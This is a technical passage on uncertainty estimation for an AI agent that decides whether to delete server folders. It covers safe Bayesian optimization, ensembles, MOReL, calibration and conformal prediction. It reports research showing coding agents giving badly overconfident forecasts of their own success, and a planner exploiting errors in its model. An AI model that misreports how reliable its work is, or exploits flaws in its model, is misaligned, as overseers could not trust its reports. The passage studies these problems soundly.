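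Choosing a very high norm to be safe doesn't solve the problem either. At twice the correct value, about two-thirds of the runs could not start, and a user who has no idea of the true norm cannot tell which values are high. The user also cannot adjust the setting by trial and error, because every trial has to be safe.

### Replacing the unknown constant

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing what to try next but doesn't use it to decide what is safe. Designers supply the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at x, the agent adds x′ to the safe set if

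y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two inputs. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to x′, so x′ is certain to be safe if L and E are correct. Changing β can no longer make the agent unsafe. The drawback is that LoSBO has no proof that it will explore enough to find the best input, although it did well in the tests.

On the server, suppose E is 0.1 percentage points and L is 0.002 percentage points per day. Starting from the measurement of 99.9% at 400 days, the agent can lower the limit by 100 days before the lower bound reaches 99.6%, so it labels every limit from 300 to 400 days safe. But a limit of 300 days deletes the finance department's year-end files before the next January, which a limit above 365 days would not do. The share of harmless deletions therefore drops suddenly at about a year, so L is too small and the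 agent is falsely certain that a 300-day limit is safe.

Fiedler and colleagues chose the Lipschitz constant because engineers can interpret it as a maximum rate of change. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is reasonable for a motor, but no law of physics limits how abruptly the value of a company's files can change. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that the constant is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm. LoSBO's perfect safety record in the table is less impressive because the researchers calculated the constant from the true test functions and added 10%.

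Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, ranks them by norm and uses a norm near the top of the ranking as the upper limit. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the limit was too low for two, or 1%, when they had allowed 10%. The proof assumes that the unknown function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. They concede that this imposes a prior on the function, so the method still faces the difficulty of choosing a prior.

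A newer method, described in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use the norm. It generates many random functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each input as the band. Some of the functions can have sudden jumps, so designers who knew about the year-end files could include a drop at 365 days. If none of the functions has such a drop, the band won't allow for it. The researchers tuned a real pendulum for 20 trials without a violation, but one successful experiment is weak evidence about how often the method fails.

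In a third approach, Wenzel and colleagues estimate the true function's norm from the smoothest function through the measured points. The agent can calculate the norm of this smoothest function, which rises towards the true norm as the points become denser, and the method estimates where the rise will stop. This requires noise-free measurements and safe access to the true function, as when engineers replace a slow controller with a fast approximation and can query the original as often as they like. An agent that takes measurements by deleting things has neither noise-free measurements nor safe access.

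*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes that the norm is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known upper limit on it. The latter points out that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about the structure of the unknown system. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, adds that a band with an unproven width may still produce usefully cautious behavior. Such a band might be enough when the agent is handling duplicate photographs, but not when it is handling the accounts.

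## Ensembles and stated confidence in learned models

A Gaussian process suits problems like choosing the server's age limit, where one number goes in and another comes out. An agent that judges a folder by its name, contents and history is more likely to use a neural network, for which nobody can compute the exact posterior. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simple substitute, the deep ensemble, which uses the differences among several trained networks' predictions as a measure of ignorance. An even simpler option for agents built on language models is to ask them how likely they are to succeed.

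### How a deep ensemble works

1. Designers choose one network design and one set of training data, such as the server's log.
2. They train several copies of the network, often five. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different random order.
3. For a new case, every network gives a probability for each outcome.
4. The agent averages these probabilities to get its prediction and uses their spread to measure its ignorance.

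Suppose five networks predict a 1%, 2%, 7%, 30% and 60% chance that the finance spreadsheets will be needed. The average is 20%, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Subtracting the average entropy of the five predictions, as with the beta distributions, leaves 0.23 bits of ignorance. If all five networks had predicted 20%, the measured ignorance would be zero. The agent should ask in both cases, because 20% is far above its 0.4% threshold, but only the disagreement in the first case suggests that the networks have learned too little about files of this kind.

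If the outcome is a quantity, such as the disk space a deletion will free, each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances measures the uncertainty due to chance, and the variance of the means measures the uncertainty due to ignorance.

Networks that start from different weights tend to settle on different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and colleagues that credits the success of ensembles to this variety, because many other approximations explore only the area around one solution. An ensemble is therefore a rough version of the enumeration algorithm, in which the agent asked whenever its remaining hypotheses disagreed. However, an ensemble checks only a few of those hypotheses instead of all of them. If one in ten of the solutions that fit the log would flag a folder as needed, there is a 59%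 chance that none of five independently drawn networks would flag it. With twenty networks, the chance is 12%.

Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, so researchers have tried letting the members share most of their weights. This can remove the disagreement between members. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that the members of BatchEnsemble, which differ only by small adjustments to a common set of weights, make nearly identical predictions. An agent that took this agreement for knowledge would be falsely certain because its members share weights.

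### What the disagreement measures

All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would change with a different sample. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured this missing variation. They imitated drawing new samples by giving the training examples random weights, and trained a separate ensemble on each reweighted version. This let them separate disagreement caused by the data from disagreement caused by random initialization and the random ordering of examples.

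They did this for four classification tasks, two with everyday photographs, one with skin lesions and one with news articles. The part from the data was on average between 21% and 55% as large as the part from training randomness. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered between 83% and 94% of the part from training randomness. These ratios imply that it captured between half and four-fifths of the total.

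Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. They suggest that adding networks may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data. Adding networks averages out random variation from training. But if the server's log contains no finance files, a hundred networks trained on it will contain no more information about finance than five. The proof linking ensembles to Bayesian ignorance also assumes realizability, which Jain and Bates admit can look doubtful for deep networks. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the clerk's year-end files, because no hypothesis in the agent's class described them correctly.

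Disagreement among the networks sets a minimum for the error but no maximum. If one network gives a folder a 1% chance of being needed and another gives it 60%, at least one of them is wrong by 29.5 percentage points or more. If all five give 0.1%, they may all be right, or they may all be wrong because finance needs the folder every January.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the calculation also never compares the new case with the training data. Designers therefore have to test whether the networks disagree about unfamiliar cases. Tangsali and colleagues trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of fastback cars, then tried them on notchbacks, which are shaped much like fastbacks, and estate cars, which have blunter rears. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a car of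 the new style has a larger average spread than a fastback, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Body style | Increase in pressure error over fastbacks | Increase in spread | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.562 |
| Estate | 34.6% | 10.8% | 0.883 |

The ensemble's spread hardly distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks, which did little harm because its predictions were almost as accurate for notchbacks. The spread did distinguish most of the estates, but it rose by less than a third as much as the error. An agent that used the spread to judge how wrong it might be would have been overconfident about the estates. Multiplying every spread by a constant would not help, because the spread for fastbacks would rise by the same factor.

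A method that does compare new cases with old ones performed worse on the estates, where its measure of ignorance scored 0.684. It replaces the network's output layer with a Gaussian process, which uses the distances between the network's internal descriptions of the cars. If the network describes an unfamiliar car in the same way as a familiar one, the Gaussian process cannot distinguish them.

Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of spread. Tangsali and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation estimated from five networks is typically off by about 35%, even with ideal independent members. A case near the threshold could therefore change its label when the designers retrain the ensemble.

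Another mistake is to combine the spreads as though the errors were independent. Tangsali and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about each car's total drag in two ways. First they combined the spreads at separate points on the surface, treating the errors as unrelated. Then they computed the drag from each network's complete prediction and compared the five totals, which gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large. A server agent estimating how many files a whole run might destroy should likewise have each network predict the total for the run, then measure how much those totals differ.

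### Credal ensembles

A credal ensemble keeps the range of its members' predictions, with or without their average. Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a folder will be needed at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 1%. The average is 0.3%, which is below the 0.4% threshold, so an agent that uses the average deletes the folder. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to the range uses the 1% estimate, which is above the threshold, so it asks first.

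A single outlying prediction is therefore enough to stop a deletion. Adding networks to the ensemble never narrows the range, so the agent asks at least as often. Wang and colleagues mention a version that can discard outlying predictions to limit the range. The agent then asks fewer questions, but the discarded prediction may be the only correct one about the folder.

Wang and colleagues object that most credal ensembles still get their disagreement from random starts, which says little about how future cases might differ from past ones. Their own method, CreDRO, prepares each member for a different amount of change:

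1. Designers give each network a fraction δ, spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1. With five networks, the fractions are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%.
2. In each batch of training examples, a network learns only from the fraction δ on which it currently does worst.
3. For a new case, the agent takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each outcome.

Learning from the worst half of the examples approximates preparing for a future in which any kind of example may be up to twice as common as in the data. In general, learning from the worst fraction δ allows for kinds of examples becoming up to 1/δ times as common. If finance files made up 1% of the server's log and the network did badly on them, the most cautious member would train as if they made up 2%. If the log contained no finance files, that member would still train on none.

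In the main test, 20 networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The test then measured how well each ensemble's ignorance separated these photographs from images in five other collections. The ordinary ensemble had ranking scores between 0.889 and 0.948, and CreDRO had scores between 0.911 and 0.974. On CIFAR-100, a related collection with different kinds of object, an ordinary ensemble scored 0.906, a credal range built from ordinary networks scored 0.916 and CreDRO scored 0.925. About half of CreDRO's improvement over the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-100 came from using the range, and the rest came from changing the training.

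An example can also be hard because its label is wrong. Corrupting 20% of the training labels lowered the score of a five-network CreDRO on images of house numbers from 0.966 to 0.889, which was still better than the other credal methods' scores. The server's log would contain such an error if it recorded a destructive deletion as harmless because nobody reported the loss. CreDRO could then emphasize the false record in training.

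A model that gives a range of probabilities can still misjudge which cases are uncertain. Wang and colleagues also compared methods on tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those used for the training images. CreDRO did best, but an earlier credal ensemble became less accurate on the remaining cases as it declined more of those it was least sure about, so an agent that relied on it to decide when to ask would have asked about the wrong cases.

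### A complete agent: MOReL

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues that supplied the known-odds definition, shows how a whole agent can use the labels "known" and "unknown". It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, entirely from recorded data, so it can't try actions out while it learns.

This creates a problem called model exploitation. A planner searches for the actions its model predicts will earn the most reward, so it tends to select actions whose reward the model greatly overestimates. Even an error that affects one case in a thousand can therefore determine what the agent does. If the server agent's model wrongly predicted that deleting the finance directory would free a lot of space and harm nobody, the planner would rank that deletion highly.

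MOReL tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. From the data, the agent learns a model of what each action does in each state.
2. It labels a combination of state and action known if it can guarantee that the model's odds there are within α of the true ones, and unknown otherwise.
3. It adds an imaginary state called HALT to the model. Every unknown combination leads to HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it pays a penalty κ at every step.
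4. It plans in this altered model and uses the resulting policy in the real world.

HALT exists only during planning, where it would steer the server agent away from unfamiliar folders. The method has no step for asking the finance department.

Theorem 1 relates a policy's value in the altered model to its value in the real world. A policy's value here is its total expected reward, with a reward one step later multiplied by γ, a number slightly below 1. Each reward lies between −R and R, and κ is R. If the agent knows how likely each starting state is, then for any policy

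V_model ≤ V_real + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

so the altered model can exaggerate how good a policy is only by a limited amount. If the agent has to estimate the starting probabilities, the limit gains a term for the error in that estimate.

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 1%, the limit on exaggeration is 198. This is too loose to be much use, because every policy's value lies between −100 and 100. Lowering α to 0.01% reduces the limit to about 2. To guarantee an α that small by counting outcomes, an agent would need about 184 million observations (by the Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence), even for an action with only two possible results. It could use fewer only if it could assume that similar states behave similarly.

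The theorem also limits how much the altered model can undervalue a policy. Besides the allowance for α, the limit includes a term

(2R/(1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown combination in the real world, and E denotes the average. With the same numbers, this term is 73 for a policy that reaches one after 100 steps and 1.3 for a policy that takes 500. The agent may therefore reject an excellent policy if it enters unfamiliar territory early. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to recorded data can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case.

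### From the guarantee to the working program

The agent can't calculate how far its model is from the truth, because it doesn't know the truth. In the working version of MOReL, four networks with different starting weights each predict the average next state for a given combination of state and action. The program labels the combination unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold that the designers tune.

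The guarantee in Theorem 1 does not apply to this substitute. The theorem requires an upper limit on the model's error, but disagreement gives only a lower limit. Comparing averages also ignores how the probabilities are distributed. For example, all four networks could predict that a faulty script destroys half a file on average and miss that it destroys either nothing or a whole file. The tuned threshold is also a distance between predicted states, and nothing converts it into a value of α.

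The planner makes this gap more dangerous because it searches the combinations labeled known for the highest predicted reward. Disagreement keeps it away from mistakes that only some of the networks make. But if all four share a mistake, the combination can still be labeled known, and the planner will choose the action if the mistake makes it look valuable enough.

Even so, MOReL did well in simulation. Kidambi and colleagues tested it on four simulated bodies that learn to move, using five sets of recorded data for each body, for 20 settings in all. Each set had about a million steps. MOReL had the best average score in 12 settings, and the next best method led in 5. MOReL had the best score in all ten settings for Ant and Hopper, and in none for HalfCheetah. The table shows one setting for each body, with data from a partly trained policy, along with MOReL's score on data from an untrained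 policy that moved at random.

| Simulated body | Best earlier method | MOReL | MOReL, data from random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,839 | 3,663 | 1,001 |
| Hopper | 2,774 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,209 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | 2,907 | 3,709 | 1,290 |

The last column shows how much the method depends on what the records contain. A random policy rarely reaches the states that good movement passes through, so a cautious agent learns little about them. On a second set of 12 standard tests, MOReL scored best on five and averaged 64.4, compared with 54.9 for the next best method.

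Kidambi and colleagues also ran the planner without the HALT safeguard. Without it, the planner at first did about as well as two earlier methods, BCQ and BEAR. After a few hundred rounds of improving the policy, its real performance could drop quickly for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, while MOReL's stayed nearly steady. MOReL's estimate of its performance also never rose much above its real performance, as would follow from the theorem if the labels were right.

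This is good evidence that penalizing disagreement helps, but weaker evidence that disagreement identifies the cases where the model is wrong. A penalty could also help by keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior, whether or not the networks were inaccurate elsewhere. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare the disagreement with the model's actual error in the states the planner chooses. High average scores also wouldn't reassure the server's operator. A simulated walker that falls over loses some points and starts again in the next run, but the company can't restart after losing its accounts.

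### Agents that state their confidence

Someone who uses a commercial language model usually can't train five copies of it, but can ask it to estimate its probability of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such estimates are. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems that typically require changes to several files. For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either beforehand from the task description and existing code, or afterwards with access to the proposed change. The estimating agents could read files but couldn't run the code.

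In a variant of the later estimate, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving a probability. The ranking score is again the chance that a success gets a higher forecast than a failure.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
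| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Ranking score before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking score after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ranking score after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident. Across all methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%.

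The models' forecasts did worse than a single fixed number would have. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. Using each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would give a score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores with any of the three prompts were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. However, the fixed forecast requires knowing the success rate in advance, and the agents did not know it. Lin and colleagues similarly found that a count of steps predicted success in a simulated household better than the agents' stated confidence did.

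Seeing the finished work may have made the ranking worse. All three models had lower ranking scores after the work than before it, though no single difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the programmer would need to know an exact setting name that was not in the code. The agent that made its estimate after the work saw a neat-looking change and gave 82%, but the change failed.

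Checking during the work was no more informative. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped sharply would have abandoned some runs that would have succeeded.

### Looking for bugs and comparing models

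Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. In one task, a one-line change was supposed to make a search return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, noticed that a later step would drop the field, and gave it 25%. The change failed. The bug-finding review cost about $0.52 per attempt, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

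For GPT, however, the prompt mostly lowered every forecast. Its forecasts fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so they were no better at separating the two. Recalibration, which adjusts the numbers using known results, corrected GPT's overconfidence much more effectively. The prompt seems to have helped the other models more. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance.

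In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both too confident about each other's changes as well as their own, so asking a different model to review a change would not remove the problem. Favoring their own work does not seem to explain the overconfidence, because only GPT did so. GPT gave its own changes an average forecast of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own changes 72% and GPT's 91%.

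Using several models as an ensemble didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. They therefore agreed and were wrong in about 76 of the 100 cases. The models were all too optimistic, even though models from different companies might be expected to differ more than copies of one network with different random starts. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those, which cuts the number of wrong agreements to about 27. The added disagreement removed many false signs of certainty, but a server agent that deleted a folder whenever three models agreed would still be taking a large risk.

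The size of the overconfidence partly reflects how hard the tasks were. The low ranking scores are a bigger concern with the server agent, because even a calibrated agent gives no warning about destructive deletions if it can't tell them from harmless ones. The scores come from only 100 programming tasks, of which Gemini solved 22, and newer models have replaced all three models tested. The scores may therefore not hold for current agents or other kinds of work.

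## Calibrating and testing the classification on held-out cases

Researchers discovered the three programming agents' overconfidence only when they compared forecasts with results. Designers can make the same comparison for any classifier, whether its probabilities come from counting, a prior, an ensemble or a language model. They need cases with known outcomes that they didn't use to build the classifier, because a network that has memorized the server's log would look perfect when tested on that log.

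The log is a poor source of test cases because it contains only folders that the agent chose to delete, and the outcome of each deletion takes a year to emerge. A random sample of all the folders is better, as long as it includes some that the agent would have deleted without asking. The agent makes a forecast for each folder, and the staff then say whether they need it. Designers should use one part of the sample to adjust the classifier and keep the rest for the final test. If they try 20 thresholds and report the error of the best one on the same folders, the reported error will usually be too low.

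### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the agent has made forecasts for 1,000 test folders. The designers group folders with similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with the share of its folders that the staff need.

| Forecast that somebody needs the folder | Folders | Average forecast | Folders needed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 600 | 0.2% | 6 | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 200 | 5% | 12 | 6% |
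| 10% to 50% | 100 | 30% | 27 | 27% |
| Above 50% | 100 | 80% | 70 | 70% |

Plotting the actual share against the average forecast gives the calibration curve, which for a calibrated agent is a straight diagonal line. Expected calibration error sums up the distance from that line:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of folders in group b, n is the total, f_b is the actual share and c_b is the average forecast. The error for this agent is 2.0 percentage points, but it depends on the grouping. If the designers put all 1,000 folders in one group, the average forecast is 12.1%, the actual share is 11.5%, and the error drops to 0.6 points because forecasts that are too low cancel others that are too high. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which of two methods looks better.

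The ranking score in the earlier tables is usually called AUROC, for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For this agent it is about 0.91, if folders in the same group count as ties.

An agent can be well calibrated but unable to rank cases by risk, or the reverse. The agent that gave all 1,000 deletions a 95% probability of being harmless, when 950 were, had a calibration error of zero and a ranking score of 0.5. Suppose another agent gives each of the 950 harmless deletions a 60% probability of being harmless and each of the 50 destructive ones 50%. Its ranking score is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 40.5 points. The first agent has the better Brier score (0.048 against 0.165, where lower is better), even though only the second separated the destructive deletions from the rest. Lin and colleagues describe Murphy's (1973) method of splitting the Brier score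 into three parts. One part measures miscalibration, another measures how well the forecasts separate cases, and the last depends only on how common the outcome is.

### The cases the agent is most certain about

Designers can test how the agent would perform if it asked about doubtful folders by sorting the test folders from lowest forecast to highest and calculating the error rate for different shares of the list. These error rates form a risk–coverage curve. In this example, two of the six needed folders in the lowest group are among the 200 with the lowest forecasts.

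| Share deleted without asking | Needed folders lost | Error rate among deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 6 | 1% |
| 80% | 18 | 2.25% |
| 90% | 45 | 5% |
| 100% | 115 | 11.5% |

The curve falls steeply at first, which is why the ranking score is high, but then flattens. Below 60%, a stricter threshold leads to more questions without lowering the error rate.

That flat part matters most because the agent would delete those folders. It forecasts a risk well under the 0.4% threshold for the 600 folders in the lowest group, so it deletes them all and loses six. At 250 units per lost file, the loss is 1,500 units, while asking about every folder would have taken 600. This group contributes only a quarter of the calibration error, because its error is just 0.8 percentage points even though the true risk is five times the forecast.

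Designers should therefore test the group labelled certain separately, and that group has to be large. Six losses in 600 folders are fairly strong evidence of a problem, since a true rate of 0.4% would produce six or more only about 4% of the time. Confirming that the rate is low enough takes more folders, because the counting bound requires 748 even if there are no losses.

### What recalibration can and cannot fix

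Recalibration adjusts an agent's probabilities to match results on held-out cases. Platt scaling starts from the classifier's raw score s and fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Temperature scaling, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as the baseline method for deep networks, fits only one number, the temperature T. It divides the network's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 moves every two-way forecast towards 50%.

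With T = 1.35, the server agent's 0.2% forecasts become 1%, which is correct, and its 80% forecasts become 74%, closer to the true 70%. But its 5% forecasts become 10% when the true share is 6%, and its 30% forecasts become 35% when the true share is 27%. Although the calibration error is still 2.0 points, the adjustment was worthwhile because it moved the error from folders the agent was about to delete to folders it was going to ask about anyway.

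Neither method changes the order of the forecasts (as long as a is positive), so the ranking score and the risk–coverage curve stay the same. The agent still can't tell the six needed folders from the other 594. All 600 now have a forecast of 1%, so the agent no longer wrongly treats them as certain, but it asks about every one, including the 594 that aren't needed. To do better, it needs information that distinguishes the six, such as when the finance department last opened them.

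### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of outcomes instead of a probability, and designers choose the error rate ε, which is how often the set may miss the true outcome. The split version keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. Suppose a folder can be unneeded, needed with a surviving copy, or needed with no copy. The designers have 19 calibration folders and set ε to 10%.

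1. They give each calibration folder a score of 1 minus the probability that the agent assigned to the true outcome. If the agent gave the truth 90%, the score is 0.10.
2. They sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here it is the 18th smallest of the 19. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new folder, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.
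4. The agent labels the outcome certain if the set has exactly one member.

If the agent assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, the set contains only "unneeded", so the agent classifies the outcome as certain. If the probabilities are 55%, 35% and 10%, the set also contains "needed with a surviving copy", and the agent asks. Under the equal-value definition it wouldn't need to ask, because deleting the folder does no harm in either case. An agent using that definition could build the same set and ask only when the outcomes in it differ in loss.

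The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new folder is no different in kind from the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It is above the 18th calibration score in at most two of those places, so the set misses the truth at most 10% of the time. In general,

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − ε

provided that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The agent's probabilities don't have to be accurate. If they are poor, the sets get larger.

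The probability in this formula is an average over possible new cases and possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can give coverage below the target. With 400 calibration cases and a target of 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred gives true coverage of roughly 81% or less. Strict targets also require more cases. To limit errors to 0.4%, the designers need at least 249 calibration cases, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every possible outcome.

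The formula also limits errors among all cases, but the harm comes from errors among the cases labelled certain. Suppose 900 of 1,000 folders get sets of several possible outcomes that include the true one, and the other 100 get a single wrong outcome. Coverage is 90%, the guaranteed level, but every "certain" label is wrong. If ε is 0.4% and the agent labels 60% of folders certain, up to 0.67% of those labels can be wrong.

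### Why there is no guarantee for each case

Like calibration, a coverage guarantee can hold on average and fail for a whole group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

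A guarantee for each individual patient would remove this weakness, but Barber and colleagues restate a proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, any method that promises 95% coverage for almost every individual, whatever the true distribution, must give ranges of infinite average length. However many patients the doctor has seen, almost certainly none was exactly like this one, so her data can't rule out a sudden change in outcomes at that point.

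A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least a chosen share of the population. Barber and colleagues show that this is possible, but that no method does meaningfully better than a crude one. With the crude method, a doctor who wants 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of patients demands 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. This makes the ranges much wider. For the server agent, a 0.4% error limit in every group that makes up at least 1% of folders would require an overall limit of 0.004%, and therefore about 25,000 calibration cases.

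Designers can do better by choosing a limited number of groups in advance. With 40 directories, they can calibrate each one separately using 249 cases for each, or just under 10,000 in all. They still have to choose the right groups, and a directory with no calibration cases gets no useful guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, including one by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

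Prediction sets can be uninformative when outcomes depend on chance. If a folder has a 50% chance of being needed, a set that must include the right answer 90% of the time will usually have to include both "needed" and "not needed". The agent could instead compute an interval for the probability itself, but *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that such an interval cannot become arbitrarily narrow if it must be valid for every distribution. Suppose every folder has a 0.4% chance of being needed, and no two folders have the same description. A 95% interval must then be at least 4 percentage points wide on average, ten times the threshold, however many folders the agent has seen.

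This is because the agent sees each folder only once. Its data would look the same whether every folder had a 0.4% chance of being needed or one folder in 250, scattered without any pattern, was certain to be needed. The counting bound shrank as the clean record grew only because it was based on the assumption that all deletions have the same failure rate.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses split conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities for the five option labels determine the prediction set. If the set has one member, the robot carries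 out that step. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole run by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct step at any point. If that probability is high enough, the set includes the correct step every time. One error limit therefore covers the whole run and doesn't grow with the number of steps, but each calibration case must also be a whole run. A 1% limit for a run of 250 deletions would require at least 99 complete runs, or 24,750 folders.

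The researchers calibrated with 400 examples, which took them 1.5 to 4 hours to label. To allow for an unlucky calibration set, they used a stricter setting than the target required. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a threshold. They tuned that threshold so that the rule gave the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo in simulation.

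| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food on a table, simpler rule | none | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food on a table, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler rule | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
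| Kitchen tasks, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | never |

With KnowNo, the robot met its targets and asked for help less often than with the simpler rule, but it still asked often. On the sorting task, it asked at least once in 92% of runs to reach a success rate of about three in four. In the kitchen tests, it did not complete every task it had planned correctly. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan, that the model receives a correct description of the scene and that people answer correctly. It covers only the choice of a step, so a correctly chosen step can still fail.

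When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% in a test without the physical robot, but the rate of asking rose to 86%. As the theory predicts, poor probabilities led to more questions without changing the success rate.

A later paper, *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), aims to reduce the number of questions by changing how the model is trained. The training rewards correct steps and penalizes the model whenever the prediction set contains another step alongside the correct one. The paper tests a small model, Gemma3-1B, on missions in a simulated grid world with six possible actions.

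| Coverage target | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without questions, ordinary training | Missions without questions, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The advantage almost disappears at 96%, although the researchers had trained the model only for a 95% target. An agent that could destroy a company's accounts needs a far stricter target than any of these. Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to translating instructions into a formal language for describing sequences of events (*ConformalNL2LTL*, 2025) and to communication among several agents (*CommCP*, 2026).

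### Testing estimates of ignorance

Designers can check a forecast against what happened, but they never observe a model's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Researchers usually test estimates of it by how well they work for another task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a model's regret, which is its expected loss on a case minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for that case.

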